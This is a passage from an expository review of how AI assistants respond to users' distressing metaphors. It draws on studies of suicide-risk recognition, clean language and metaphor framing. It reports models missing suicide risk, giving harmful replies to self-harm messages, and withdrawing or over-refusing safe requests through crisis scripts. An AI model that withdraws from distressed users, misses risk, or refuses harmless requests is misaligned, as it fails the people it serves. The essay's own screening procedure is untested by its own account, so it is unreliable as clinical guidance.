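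In July 2025, Judd and colleagues, from Sentio University and UL Research Institutes, had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in spring 2025. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, in an order randomised once for each client. The participants rephrased each disclosure, then marked whether the reply recognised the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource and invited the client to go on talking. They marked 829 replies in total.

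In the first turn, the model acknowledged the risk for an estimated 85% of prompts about past self-injury but only 27% of prompts about past suicidal thoughts. The range for suicidal thoughts is wide (16% to 43%), but it doesn't overlap with the range for self-injury. Self-injury may be easier to recognize because it is a visible act with a familiar name, though the study didn't test this. If a model can miss past suicidal thoughts when a therapist is deliberately describing them, it could easily miss them in a metaphor.

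OLMo also became less likely to invite the client to continue as the conversations went on. It did so in 14% of all replies, and by the seventh message it was about 16% as likely to do so as at the start. Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal and warn that it could make users feel stigmatised. However, the number of risk factors rose with every message, so the study can't show whether OLMo was responding to the risk or to the length of the conversation. The study also tested only one model, and many stronger ones have appeared since.

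In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues audited five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis", the label it gave to 60% of them. It also scored the models' replies, including its own, from 1 (harmful) to 5.

| Model | Released | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
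|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 0.26% | under 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 0.51% | 1.92% |

The overall rates are low partly because many of the messages were harmless. When the researchers read the replies, they found that all five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially those phrased as requests for information. When someone asked whether they could hurt themselves without feeling pain, GPT-4o mini replied as if it were a medical question. Models did this even though a model could label such messages as signs of a crisis. The researchers don't give a separate rate for indirect messages, so this weakness is less firmly established than the rates in the table.

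A request for creative writing can hide distress in the same way. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models and found them far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Someone who asks for a poem about a house whose lights go out may want only a poem, but an assistant can't tell from the request alone.

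### Whether recognising distress leads to a referral

Two studies from 2026 looked at whether models direct users to human help. For *Please Reach Out* (2026), Benson, Bhatia and colleagues wrote 840 short messages based on standard depression and anxiety questionnaires, covering 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, from none to severe. They tested Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024); Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 3 7B (all 2025); and GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 (both 2025), which they ran in March 2026.

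The messages about suicide were euphemisms, such as "I want to go away forever." All eight models recommended some kind of human help for nearly all of them. This is encouraging, because "go away" is a metaphor for dying. But it is a very common one, and the dataset contains only 15 messages about suicide, so the result may not carry over to metaphors that users make up.

The models referred people to different kinds of help. GPT-5 mini always gave a helpline for these messages but rarely suggested a mental health professional, while Llama, Qwen and OLMo suggested professionals more often than helplines. Across the whole dataset, replies averaged 358 words and helplines appeared about two thirds of the way through, where a distressed reader might never reach them.

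Referrals usually fell when a message came after a line such as "You are helping me write a story", and they fell by more than half for most models when the researchers told the models to play a fictional character. A metaphor could have a similar effect if it made a real disclosure look like fiction, but nobody has tested this.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models available in mid-2026. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, 165 of which expressed distress only implicitly, and set out what a good reply to each should contain. The middle-ranked model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising distress, while Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, met 20.2%. Both scores combine conversations with implicit and explicit distress.

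Even when models fully recognised the crisis, in 35.3% of conversations they missed at least one resource or safety step the clinicians had specified. However, in a sample of 200 such failures, 94.5% of the conversations still offered some route to human help, though often a more generic one than the clinicians wanted.

Neither study counts asking the user about suicide as a separate outcome. A referral is useful when the danger is clear, but a metaphor often leaves it unclear. Giving a phone number without asking any questions does not establish what the user meant.

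### How well models identify and interpret metaphor

Research on metaphor in general suggests that language models are good at handling it, though there is some doubt about how they do so. Fuoli and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of getting models to mark the metaphors in a text. The best method, which gave a model extra training on examples, reached a median F1 score of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the model marked exactly the metaphors that human coders did. Many of the errors were in cases where linguists also disagree.

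Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024) asked GPT-4 to explain unfamiliar metaphors taken from poetry. Human judges who didn't know that some explanations came from an AI rated GPT-4's above those of college students.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri are more sceptical in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025). They tested models on several existing datasets that involved answering questions about a text or deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Performance depended more on sentence length and word overlap between sentences than on whether they contained a metaphor. A model can therefore pass some metaphor tests by matching words. For example, a model could easily judge whether "the lights are off in my house" implies "my house is dark" because the sentences share words, but its answer would reveal nothing about the speaker.

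Newer models may depend less on such cues. But even perfect skill at these tasks would not solve the assistant's problem, because each task has an answer that the researchers consider correct, and a user's private metaphor has none. An assistant that is very good at explaining poems may even be more likely to offer an explanation too soon.

Surface cues can also mislead the systems built around a model. In *DistressBench*, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to the developer or to the service they used to access the model. It blocked 34.2% of replies in conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8% in conversations about planning suicide. The filter would probably have allowed a reply to a quiet sentence about a dark house, but it might have blocked the reply to an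 angry sentence with no suicidal meaning.

### Idioms of distress

Some expressions of suffering are shared by a whole community. The anthropologist Mark Nichter called these idioms of distress in a 1981 study of women in South India. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe, for instance, talk about *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". Kaiser and colleagues (2015) reviewed 138 publications on "thinking too much" idioms from around the world and found that they overlap with depression, anxiety and trauma but don't correspond to any one of them.

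A literal reader might take "I'm thinking too much" as a complaint about overwork and suggest a break. A reader trained in Western psychiatry might translate it into "rumination" or "depression". That could point to useful treatment, but it could also miss what the speaker is worried about, such as poverty, a bereavement or a family quarrel. It can also cause offence. Kohrt and Harper (2008) describe how people in Nepal distinguish the heart-mind, which holds feelings and memories, from the brain-mind, which governs thought and behaviour. Trouble in the heart-mind is ordinary suffering, while trouble in the brain-mind suggests madness and brings stigma. An assistant that responds to a remark about a troubled heart-mind by suggesting a mental disorder may imply that the trouble is in the speaker's brain-mind.

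Many idioms refer to the body. Some Cambodians describe *khyâl* attacks, in which a wind rises through the body and threatens to stop the breath or burst the vessels of the neck. Many of them mean this literally, so an assistant shouldn't assume that the speaker is using a metaphor.

Benson and colleagues' results suggest how models might misread bodily idioms. All eight models were more likely to recommend a doctor or other general healthcare for physical symptoms, and mental health professionals and helplines for emotional ones. They also tried to diagnose the user in 23.5% of the replies that a team member checked. A user who expressed grief as a pain in the heart might therefore get advice about cardiology, or a diagnosis they hadn't asked for. This is an inference, because the study used English messages based on American questionnaires. Chest pain can also be an emergency, which is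 another reason to ask what the user means.

Knowing the idiom helps an assistant ask a better question, but it doesn't show what a particular user means by it. Two Shona speakers who say they are thinking too much may have different troubles, and one of them may be suicidal.

### When a harmless figure of speech sets off a crisis script

People say that a job is killing them, that they died of embarrassment, or that they want to crawl into a hole. If an assistant responds by expressing concern, refusing to discuss the matter and listing helplines, the user may feel accused or speak less freely next time.

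False alarms are hard to avoid when few of the users being screened are suicidal. Nobody knows how many users who describe themselves in dark metaphors are suicidal, but if it were 20 in 1,000, a detector that caught 90% of them and correctly cleared 90% of the others would flag 18 people in danger and 98 who were not. About five in six of its alarms would be false.

Human experts also disagree about which messages signal a crisis. The four who labelled messages for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues reached only moderate agreement. When one labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time.

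Some evidence suggests that models overreact. Röttger and colleagues (2024) built XSTest, a test that includes safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and found that some models of the time refused many of them. Benson and colleagues found that all eight of their models recommended professional help for "My energy levels have not changed much." Neither test used harmless metaphors from people who were upset, so the rate of false alarms for sentences like the one about the house is unknown.

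A crisis script does more harm than a plain question when the user isn't in danger, because it assumes that they are and often ends the conversation. GPT-4o mini, for example, frequently told people in the audit that it couldn't provide the help they needed. A single question about suicide takes a moment to answer, and a user who says no can go on talking about the house. Missing a suicidal user is much worse than asking an unnecessary question, so an assistant should ask fairly readily and keep the rest of the script for users who say yes or are plainly in danger.

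### Choosing the first reply

Nobody has tested a procedure for handling metaphors of this kind. The one below combines the evidence on asking with the need to let the user say what the metaphor means. Its most debatable step is the fourth, which delays the plain question by one turn. The user might not send another message, which is a reason to ask at once if the assistant knows of a past suicide attempt or has other grounds for concern.

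1. **Read the whole message and the conversation around it.** If the user writes, "Brutal week, I'm a house with the lights off, back on Monday", they are almost certainly tired. The assistant can respond to the tiredness without asking about suicide.
2. **If the user has mentioned wanting to die, a method or a goodbye, leave the image.** The assistant should ask plainly whether the user is thinking about killing themselves, unless they have already said so. If they are, it should ask whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out. If the danger is immediate, it should urge them to call emergency services or a crisis line and to get someone to stay with them, and it should keep talking.
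3. **If the image suggests an ending, ask plainly in the same reply.** "I'm a house with the lights off, and they're not coming back on" could describe despair or a decision. The assistant can briefly repeat the user's words and then ask about suicide.
4. **If the line stands alone, ask about the image first.** When "I'm a house with the lights off" is all the user has written, one open question gives them room to explain. If they answer "I just don't want anyone to knock", the assistant has learned something about hiding but still doesn't know whether they are safe. It should ask the plain question next, unless the answer has made the danger clearly unlikely.
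5. **If the user says no, accept the answer and return to what they meant.** The assistant should ask again only if something new gives it reason to.

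## Repeating the user's words and asking about them

Once an assistant has checked for danger, it can return to what the user meant. Repeating the user's metaphor and asking about it are the two replies that add the least to it. Both are harder than they look, because people often paraphrase when they mean to repeat and suggest an answer when they mean to ask.

### David Grove's clean language

Clean language is the best-known method for asking about a metaphor without adding to it. The counselling psychologist David Grove devised it in the 1980s while treating people with traumatic memories. He wanted to keep the therapist's own metaphors out of the conversation, so he built his questions from the client's exact words and a few ideas that almost any experience involves, such as kind, place and time.

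Two of the basic questions are "What kind of X is that?" and "Is there anything else about X?", where X is the client's words. Paul Tosey, a management researcher, gives both in *Clean Language in Research Interviews* (2014), an article in the magazine Rapport about interviews with six managers on work-life balance. Eleven such questions made up 85% of what the interviewer asked. None of the managers described their lives as a balance, though some used related images such as juggling. An interviewer who kept asking about their balance could easily have missed how they described their own lives.

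Grove used a longer sequence in therapy. Pincus and Sheikh (2011), in *David Grove's Metaphors for Healing*, illustrate it with a patient who has a painful shoulder:

1. **"And what would you like to have happen?"** The patient might want the pain to stop.
2. **"And when you have pain, how do you know you have pain?"** The patient might feel the shoulder tightening, which is more personal than "pain".
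3. **"And whereabouts is pain?"** Grove generally asked about three questions of this kind, to find the exact place.
4. **"And does it have a size or a shape?"** The patient might now describe a big square knot, like one that ties down a tent.
5. **"And what kind of knot?" "And is there anything else about a knot?"** These fill in the image.
6. **"And what happens next?"** This moves the image forward in time.

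The first four questions help a client find an image. Someone who writes "I'm a house with the lights off" already has one, so an assistant can start at the fifth step. It can ask what kind of house or what kind of "off" the user means, and then whether there is anything else about it.

The sixth step needs more caution. Grove believed that such images come from the moment just before a trauma and that the questions help the client move through the trauma. Pincus and Sheikh therefore tell therapists to expect things to get worse before they improve. They also expect some clients to enter a trance. A therapist can see how the client is reacting and slow down or stop, but an assistant can't. It should use only the simpler questions and not attempt trauma treatment. Grove's theory is also unproven, since Pincus and Sheikh explain the method and describe a case but don't report a trial.

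### Three ways a question leads

In *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*, Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022) searched the literature on research interviews for an account of what makes a question leading. They found little beyond advice to avoid such questions, so they worked out three features of leading questions.

**Introduced content** is anything in the question that the person hasn't mentioned. "Were you frightened, or anxious?" offers two feelings, and the person may choose one even if neither quite fits. An assistant that asked "Is it lonely in there?" would add loneliness to the person's house metaphor.

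**Presupposition** means taking something for granted. "What did you do then?" assumes that the person did something, whereas "And then what happened?" assumes only that something happened. "How did that make you feel?" assumes that an event caused a feeling. Presuppositions are easy to miss because the listener has to accept them, at least briefly, to make sense of the question. "How long have the lights been off?" stays close to the user's words but assumes that the lights were once on.

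**Evaluation** is an opinion about what the person said. "Really, nothing's changed?" expresses doubt and may make people less sure of their own experience. Cairns-Lee and colleagues also count approval, such as "Exactly right!", as evaluation. By that standard, an assistant that calls the house "a powerful image" is leading the user, who may feel they should produce another.

An open question can still add an assumption to the user's metaphor. For example, "What made you turn the lights off?" assumes that the user turned them off. "Is there anything else about that?" is a closed question, since the user can answer yes or no, but it leaves them free to say anything.

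The wording of a question can sway people's memories as well as their answers about suicide. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Estimates were about 7 miles per hour higher when the question used the verb "smashed" instead of "hit". A user working out what their own metaphor means has even less to check a suggestion against than those viewers, who had just seen the crashes.

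### How "cool off" entered an interview

Cairns-Lee and colleagues show how this happens with an interview about anger that Clark Moustakas's 1994 textbook presents as an example of open-ended interviewing. The interviewee had been mad at her grandmother. She said she knew how to keep her mouth shut, and told herself her grandmother would have to stop talking sooner or later. The interviewer then asked, "Do you cool off by telling yourself that?" and she said yes.

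The phrase "cool off" describes anger as heat. Cairns-Lee and colleagues identify this metaphor as the interviewer's, so the interviewee's "yes" is poor evidence that she thinks of anger that way. She had just explained that she keeps quiet around her grandmother, and she may have been going along with the interviewer too.

Later, the interviewer asked what the feeling was like "that you have to let something out". She answered that it "has to come out" and that otherwise "it's all going to build up". She was now adding details to an image of pressure that the interviewer had put into words. But she had already said that she felt better after crying, so the idea of release may have been partly hers. Cairns-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how she would have answered a different question.

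An assistant should be similarly cautious about a user's agreement. If it writes "It sounds as if your battery is flat" and the user replies "yeah, completely flat", the description may fit, or the user may be too tired to correct it. Details the user adds unprompted are better evidence, though the interview shows that these too can build on a metaphor that someone else introduced.

### Simple and complex reflections

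When counsellors give a person's meaning back to them, they call it a reflection. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, a style for people unsure whether to change a habit such as drinking, distinguish two kinds. According to Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, a simple reflection restates what the person has just said with little or no added meaning, while a complex one adds emphasis or a guess about what they left unsaid. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* states that simple reflections typically use different words from the client's.

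Paraphrasing a plain statement does little to change its meaning. If someone says "I drink most nights" and the counsellor replies "So you're drinking more nights than not", the facts stay the same. Paraphrasing a metaphor is riskier, because even a near-synonym can change the image. This is why Cairns-Lee and colleagues exclude paraphrases from clean repeats, which are accurate recaps of the person's own words.

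| Reply to "I'm a house with the lights off" | Kind | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| "A house with the lights off." | Exact repeat | Adds no new words |
| "Your lights have gone out." | Intended as a simple reflection | Makes the darkness something that happened to the user, and brings the image closer to death |
| "You're sitting in the dark." | Intended as a simple reflection | Turns the user from the house into a person inside it |
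| "You've nothing left to give anyone." | Complex reflection | Decides that the lights stand for energy, and that other people want some |

The second and third replies each rule out something the user might have meant, such as having switched the lights off on purpose, though both would seem like ordinary good listening.

Reflecting more often doesn't seem to help clients by itself. Elliott and colleagues pooled results from 43 samples, with 2,710 clients, and found almost no relation between therapists' use of reflections and how well clients did (an average correlation of 0.02). This was true within sessions, after sessions and at the end of treatment, and complex reflections did no better than simple ones.

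These studies recorded whether or how often therapists reflected, not how well. They counted tactful and clumsy reflections the same, so tactful ones may help and clumsy ones may do harm. Earlier meta-analyses that Elliott and colleagues cite did find a moderate correlation (0.28) between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes. This gives some reason to think that understanding the client matters more than using a particular form of words, although this is only a correlation too.

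In a transcript that Elliott and colleagues reproduce, a therapist's reflection was wrong about how a client called Paula criticised herself. Paula sighed, paused for 8.8 seconds and said no. Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to be more tentative the further they move from the client's own words, and to correct themselves when the client hesitates. An assistant can't hear a sigh, and a long pause may mean only that the user has stepped away. It therefore has more reason than a therapist to stay close to what the user wrote.

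### Language matching and empathy

If staying close to a client's words shows understanding, therapists who sound like their clients might seem more empathic. Sarah Peregrine Lord and colleagues tested something like this in 2015. They analysed 122 sessions by 122 therapists in the United States, according to *Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, and measured how much client and therapist used the same function words, such as pronouns. Sessions rated high for empathy had more of this matching than those rated low, *The influence of age on brief motivational intervention for unhealthy alcohol use* reports. The link held after Lord and colleagues accounted for how often the therapists used reflections.

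Repeating a metaphor is different from matching function words. *Modeling Linguistic (A)Synchrony* describes a session in which therapist and client echoed each other's phrases, but software scored their language very differently. On "clout", which reflects how much authority a speaker's wording conveys, the therapist scored 91 and the client 38. The therapist repeated the client's words but sounded like an expert giving instructions. An assistant could likewise repeat "a house with the lights off" and still sound nothing like the user.

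Lord's correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Therapists who understand a client may use similar phrasing without trying, and clients may start to talk like a therapist they trust. Some pairs may just get on well. Outside observers gave the ratings, and they may have taken similar speech as a sign of empathy whether or not the client felt understood.

Researchers could settle some of this with an experiment in which therapists match their clients' language in some sessions and not in others. Until they do, the finding is a poor reason to make an assistant imitate a user's pronouns, slang or spelling. A distressed person could take the imitation as mockery.

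### Outcome evidence for clean language

There seems to be no controlled trial of clean language as a treatment for psychological distress. GoodTherapy, an online directory of therapists, reports that a July 2024 search of the medical database PubMed found no studies of clean language in healthcare. Dorman and Rees's *Using the communication technique of Clean Language in healthcare*, published in December 2024, surveyed 32 people, 23 of whom had used the method. It recorded the effects these 23 had noticed and can't show whether patients benefited.

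Much of the literature comes from people who practise or teach the method. James Lawley, who with Penny Tompkins developed Grove's work into an approach called symbolic modelling, keeps a list of more than 150 works, *Publications using David Grove's ideas*. Most concern research interviews, coaching, education or organisations. Those on therapy are mainly descriptions and case studies.

The list does include some measured results from coaching. In a 2015 study, Nancy Doyle and Almuth McDowall had 95 dyslexic adults and 41 of their managers rate the adults' performance at work before and after coaching, and the ratings rose. But people who have put time into coaching may expect to see an improvement. Doyle's later doctoral research added control groups, but the coaching also drew on goal-setting theory, so any gains can't be attributed to clean language alone.

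*Exploring metaphorical representations of organisational change* (Robinson, 2012) is the nearest thing to a controlled test of clean language and well-being. The participants worked for a British health service body undergoing reorganisation. One group had an hour-long individual clean language session, another attended a 90-minute clean language workshop, and a control group had neither. Twelve weeks later, well-being had changed more favourably in both clean language groups than in the control group (p = 0.047).

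That result only just reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, the groups were small, and Robinson tested six aspects of well-being as well as the total. She also worked for the organisation and had studied the method with Lawley and Tompkins. She asked staff to explore organisational change "at its best", so her study provides little evidence about the effects of asking someone to describe a dark house.

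In *'It's like slow juicing…'*, Cott (2020) played recordings of therapy sessions back to three clients and their therapists. The clients described being guided through their own metaphors and reaching insights they could later apply to their difficulties. All three therapists had specialised training in this kind of work, and Cott studied how the sessions felt, not whether the clients recovered.

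None of this evidence is an independent test of whether clean questions relieve distress. The narrower case for using them in an assistant is that they leave more of the metaphor's meaning to the user and may prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Angus and Rennie found.

### Mechanical replies, tiring questions and neutrality

Repetition can sound mechanical, a fault made famous by Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA. The program imitated a therapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions, without understanding them. A user who gets their own sentence back from an assistant may suspect that it doesn't understand them either. Grove's phrasing makes this worse in text, because therapists are meant to say it slowly and gently, and a typed question beginning "And when a house has the lights off" looks strange.

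An assistant can repeat a few of the user's key words instead of the whole sentence, do so only occasionally, and add something ordinary such as "I'm glad you told me." That remark is strictly an evaluation, but of the user's decision to speak, not of the house metaphor.

Questions can also tire someone who is already exhausted. Grove's sequence may involve three questions about location alone, which is a lot for someone who has barely managed to type one line. An assistant should ask at most one question per message, and sometimes none. Cairns-Lee and colleagues think that repeating a person's words encourages them to reflect and can make a question unnecessary. If the user asks what to do about not sleeping, the assistant should answer that question.

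The most serious objection is that no question is neutral. Cairns-Lee and colleagues accept this, and treat "clean" and "leading" as the two ends of a scale. Even in 19 interviews by experienced practitioners, about one in ten of the interviewer's contributions was leading. Repeating the user's exact words also involves choosing which words to repeat, since "lights off" draws attention to the darkness and "a house" does not.

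Some of Grove's own questions add to what the client said. "And what would a knot like to do?" implies that the knot has wishes. If a client felt a whirlpool in the head and a rock in the stomach, Grove might ask whether the whirlpool could go to the rock, which comes close to extending the metaphor. Even his careful use of "it" separates the trouble from the person. Malkomsen and colleagues interviewed psychodynamic therapists, some of whom disliked hearing patients talk about depression as something separate from themselves. In a thesis that draws on conversations with seven therapists, Lloyd questions whether a metaphor belongs to either client or therapist, since the two develop it together.

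These are good reasons not to call such questions neutral, but some leave the user much freer than others. "What kind of off is that?" leaves room for a power cut, an unpaid bill, an early night or someone flipping the switch. "Who turned them off?" implies that someone did. An assistant can also allow for its own influence by giving less weight to an answer that only repeats a word the assistant supplied.

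### A four-turn example

Suppose a user has described themselves in a metaphor and told the assistant that they aren't thinking about suicide. The assistant then returns to the metaphor and writes, "You said you're a house with the lights off. What kind of off is that?" The first sentence repeats the user's description without adding to it. The question is about the word "off" and assumes only that lights can be off in more than one way.

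The user answers, "Off on purpose. So nobody knocks." The answer now includes a decision, a reason for it and people who might come to the door, so exhaustion and abandonment seem less likely to be the main meaning. If the user had stopped at "off on purpose", the assistant would have had grounds to ask about suicide again.

The assistant replies, "So nobody knocks. Is there anything else about that?" This adds no content, though it steers the user towards the knocking. A sympathetic friend might have asked, "Who are you hiding from?", which adds the ideas of hiding and of someone to hide from.

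"My sister," the user writes. "She comes round and tidies. I'd let her in if she'd just sit down." The user has now added a particular person, what she does wrong and what would make them open the door, though the assistant never suggested that the door could open. The sister and her tidying are probably real, so the assistant can ask in plain words whether the user has ever told her they'd like her to just sit down.

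## Adding to the metaphor or offering another meaning

In the exchange about the sister who tidies, the user supplied every important detail, including the door that might open. Therapists often add such details or offer the client a different image, and many believe this helps. An assistant could do the same, and a tired user might prefer it to another question, but one added detail usually brings in others.

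### What one added detail brings with it

Suppose the assistant had replied to "I'm a house with the lights off" by asking, "Who turned the lights off?" This leading question assumes that the lights were on until someone turned them off, presumably for a reason, and perhaps an unkind one. If the user answers "I suppose I did", they have taken responsibility for the darkness. Since people who can turn lights off can usually turn them on again, the user may then wonder why they haven't.

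The user's sentence contains none of this, and would fit a house that nobody has moved into yet.

Gentler additions to the metaphor also have implications. "Is there a lamp on anywhere?" sounds hopeful, but a user who answers no has now said that the whole house is dark. Offering to look for the fuse box implies that the darkness is a fault, when the user may have turned the lights off so that nobody would knock.

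A user won't necessarily draw these conclusions. The best evidence on whether people do comes from experiments on framing. *Cancer experience in metaphors*, a 2024 review, uses "framing" to mean the way a choice of metaphor makes some inferences, judgements and feelings about a subject come more easily than others.

### Framing experiments on illness

Hendricks and Boroditsky (2016), in *Emotional Implications of Metaphor*, gave 503 people a short passage about Joe, a man who has just learned he has cancer. About half read that every day would be a battle and that other people had written about their time on the battlefield. The rest read about a journey and a path. The passages were otherwise the same. Readers then rated two statements about Joe from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

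| Statement | Mean rating, battle | Mean rating, journey | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe will feel guilty about not doing enough if he doesn't recover | 2.87 | 2.50 | 0.24 |
| Joe can make peace with his experience | 5.05 | 5.35 | 0.25 |

These effects are small. The effect size gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. An effect size of 0.24 means that a randomly chosen battle reader would expect more guilt than a randomly chosen journey reader about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap between men's and women's guilt ratings was larger, at 0.31.

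Readers also took up the metaphor they had been given. When Hendricks and Boroditsky asked them to write more about Joe, 42% of the battle readers used battle metaphors, compared with 18% of the journey readers. Similarly, 17% of the journey readers used journey metaphors, compared with 5% of the battle readers. This may matter more to an assistant than the ratings do, because users may pick up the details it introduces in the same way.

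The team later reported five experiments, apparently including this one, with 1,629 participants in all. Hendricks (2019) writes in *When talking about cancer, metaphors matter* that, on average, people who read about a battle expected more guilt and less peace than people who read about a journey. The effect was about as large among readers who had had cancer or seen someone close to them go through it. In one experiment, where Joe had depression, the difference was in the same direction but on its own could easily have been chance (p = 0.12). Because everybody read one metaphor or the other, the experiments can't show whether the battle made Joe's prospects look worse or the journey made them look better.

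*The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2020) reported mixed results from four studies with about 970 people, most of whom had never had cancer. Treatment seemed harder to people who read a battle metaphor than to those who read a journey metaphor or none. The pooled effect was 0.23, though only two of the four studies found a significant difference on their own. In the first study, Hauser and Schwarz also attempted a rough replication of Hendricks's findings by asking how much control the patient had over her recovery and how much effort she would make. The metaphor made no difference to the answers.

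They had also predicted that the battle metaphor would make readers more fatalistic about preventing cancer, since people can surrender in a battle. It did, with battle readers scoring 2.53 on a five-point scale and journey readers 2.24, although more battle readers than journey readers (19% against 11%) had dropped out before reaching those questions. They also expected battle readers to be quicker to see a doctor about a worrying symptom, since soldiers watch for the enemy, but they were no quicker, and about a third of each group gave answers that marked them as likely to delay.

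Two researchers thought hard about what the "battle" metaphor implies, and they were right about some implications and wrong about others. An assistant that adds a lamp to a stranger's metaphor of a house is also guessing what the metaphor implies, but for one person and with much less preparation.

Averages also hide how differently people use the same metaphor. Semino, Demjén and colleagues (2017), in *The online use of Violence and Journey metaphors by patients with cancer*, studied half a million words from a British online forum and found that patients used both kinds of metaphor in empowering and disempowering ways. One patient described herself as "fast becoming a chemo veteran", which sounds rather proud. Another felt like a failure for not winning. *Battle, Journey, Imprisonment and Burden*, a 2020 study of Swedish blogs by people with advanced cancer, found that individual bloggers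 tended to use several metaphors. An assistant that elaborates too much on a user's first metaphor could make it awkward for them to use a different one the next day.

### The swamp experiments

In most framing experiments, participants answer questions about someone else's trouble. Researchers in acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) have tested whether a metaphor changes what people do when they are in pain themselves. ACT teaches people to make room for unpleasant feelings when doing so lets them act on what they value. One of its stock metaphors is a swamp that a person has to swim across to reach something important.

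In *Empirical Investigation of the Verbal Cues Involved in Delivering Experiential Metaphors*, Ramírez, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) recruited 84 students at a university in Bogotá. Each student put a hand into circulating water at 3 to 4 degrees Celsius and kept it there for as long as possible. Four reached the five-minute safety limit and took no further part. The other 80 listened to a recording about a cold swamp and then put their hand back in the water.

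The recordings differed in two ways, which gave four groups of 20. The swimmer was the listener in half the recordings and somebody called Paolo or Paola in the rest. Half of each kind also included pauses and prompts, such as an invitation to spend 30 seconds thinking about what lay on the far side and how it would feel to want to get there.

| Swimmer | Prompts to elaborate | Second time as a percentage of the first (mean) | Standard deviation |
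|---|---|---|---|
| The listener | Yes | 268 | 167 |
| The listener | No | 181 | 73 |
| Paolo or Paola | Yes | 205 | 100 |
| Paolo or Paola | No | 175 | 76 |

A score of 100 means that a student lasted as long as before, and 200 means twice as long. Ramírez and colleagues used percentages because people vary widely in how long they can stand cold water. But percentages make gains from a short first attempt look large. A student who goes from 10 seconds to 30 scores 300, while one who goes from 100 seconds to 120 scores 120, though both lasted 20 seconds longer. The most successful group had averaged only 35 seconds the first time, compared with 66 seconds for the group that heard about Paolo or Paola with prompts, so the measure may explain part of the gap between their scores. It can't explain all of the results, because the group with the lowest score had started at 33 seconds.

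The best recording worked unevenly, with a standard deviation of 167. Half of that group lasted more than two and a half times as long as before, compared with four to six students in each other group. Ramírez and colleagues compared six possible patterns of results. They had predicted that imagining oneself as the swimmer would help only in combination with the prompts, and this pattern was the most probable of the six, though its probability was only 0.55. The students' ratings of how much the water hurt changed by about the same amount in every group, so the recording seems to have affected how long they put up with the pain rather than how strong it felt.

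Earlier experiments had suggested that a metaphor works better when it shares physical properties with the pain. In 2016, Sierra and colleagues found that students kept their hands in cold water longer after hearing about a cold swamp than after hearing about a filthy one. Criollo and colleagues found a similar result in 2018.

But Pendrous, Hulbert-Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Appetitive augmental functions and common physical properties in a pain-tolerance metaphor*, could not reproduce this. They registered their plan in advance, automated the procedure and analysed data from 84 people at a British university. A cold swamp did no better than a foul-smelling one, and putting something important on the far side made no significant difference either. When they left out an adjustment for how well people reasoned by analogy, participants as a whole lasted longer the second time, whichever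 version they had heard. Practice alone could explain that, so the metaphor may not account for all of the improvement in Bogotá, where no group did the task twice without hearing about the swamp.

Sierra's team responded with a list of 13 differences between the two studies. *In search of scope*, the reply by Hulbert-Williams, Pendrous and colleagues, accepted that some of these might explain the different results, but pointed out that the 2016 paper hadn't mentioned nine of them as things that could matter. If the effect depends on well-placed pauses, or on listeners who have never heard of ACT, it is much narrower than Sierra's team suggested when they advised therapists to design metaphors this way. This argument seems right, and for now the claim about shared physical properties is too shaky to build into an assistant.

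Even if all the swamp findings held up, they would be weak evidence for how to respond to a user's own metaphor. The experimenters supplied the swamp metaphor, and no student had described their pain that way. The pain was physical and harmless, and it stopped when the student took their hand out of the cold water. Ramírez and colleagues do note that a recorded metaphor resembles a digital intervention more than therapy, which makes the experiment slightly more relevant to an assistant. But in the laboratory, lasting longer counted as success. The swamp metaphor implies that the discomfort is worth bearing and that the only way forward is through it. A user distressed by a violent partner or an eighty-hour work week may need to leave the situation instead.

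The script's open-endedness is still worth borrowing. It described what was on the far side of the swamp only as the most important thing to the listener, and the prompts gave people time to decide what that was. An assistant that adds a detail can leave it similarly open. But even an open detail assumes that there is something to put there, and someone without hope may not be able to think of anything.

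### The case for offering another meaning

The main argument for offering another meaning is that some metaphors hurt the people who use them. Someone who calls themselves a broken machine is comparing themselves to something that other people either repair or throw away. A listener who repeats the phrase and asks what kind of machine may only help them describe the damage in more detail.

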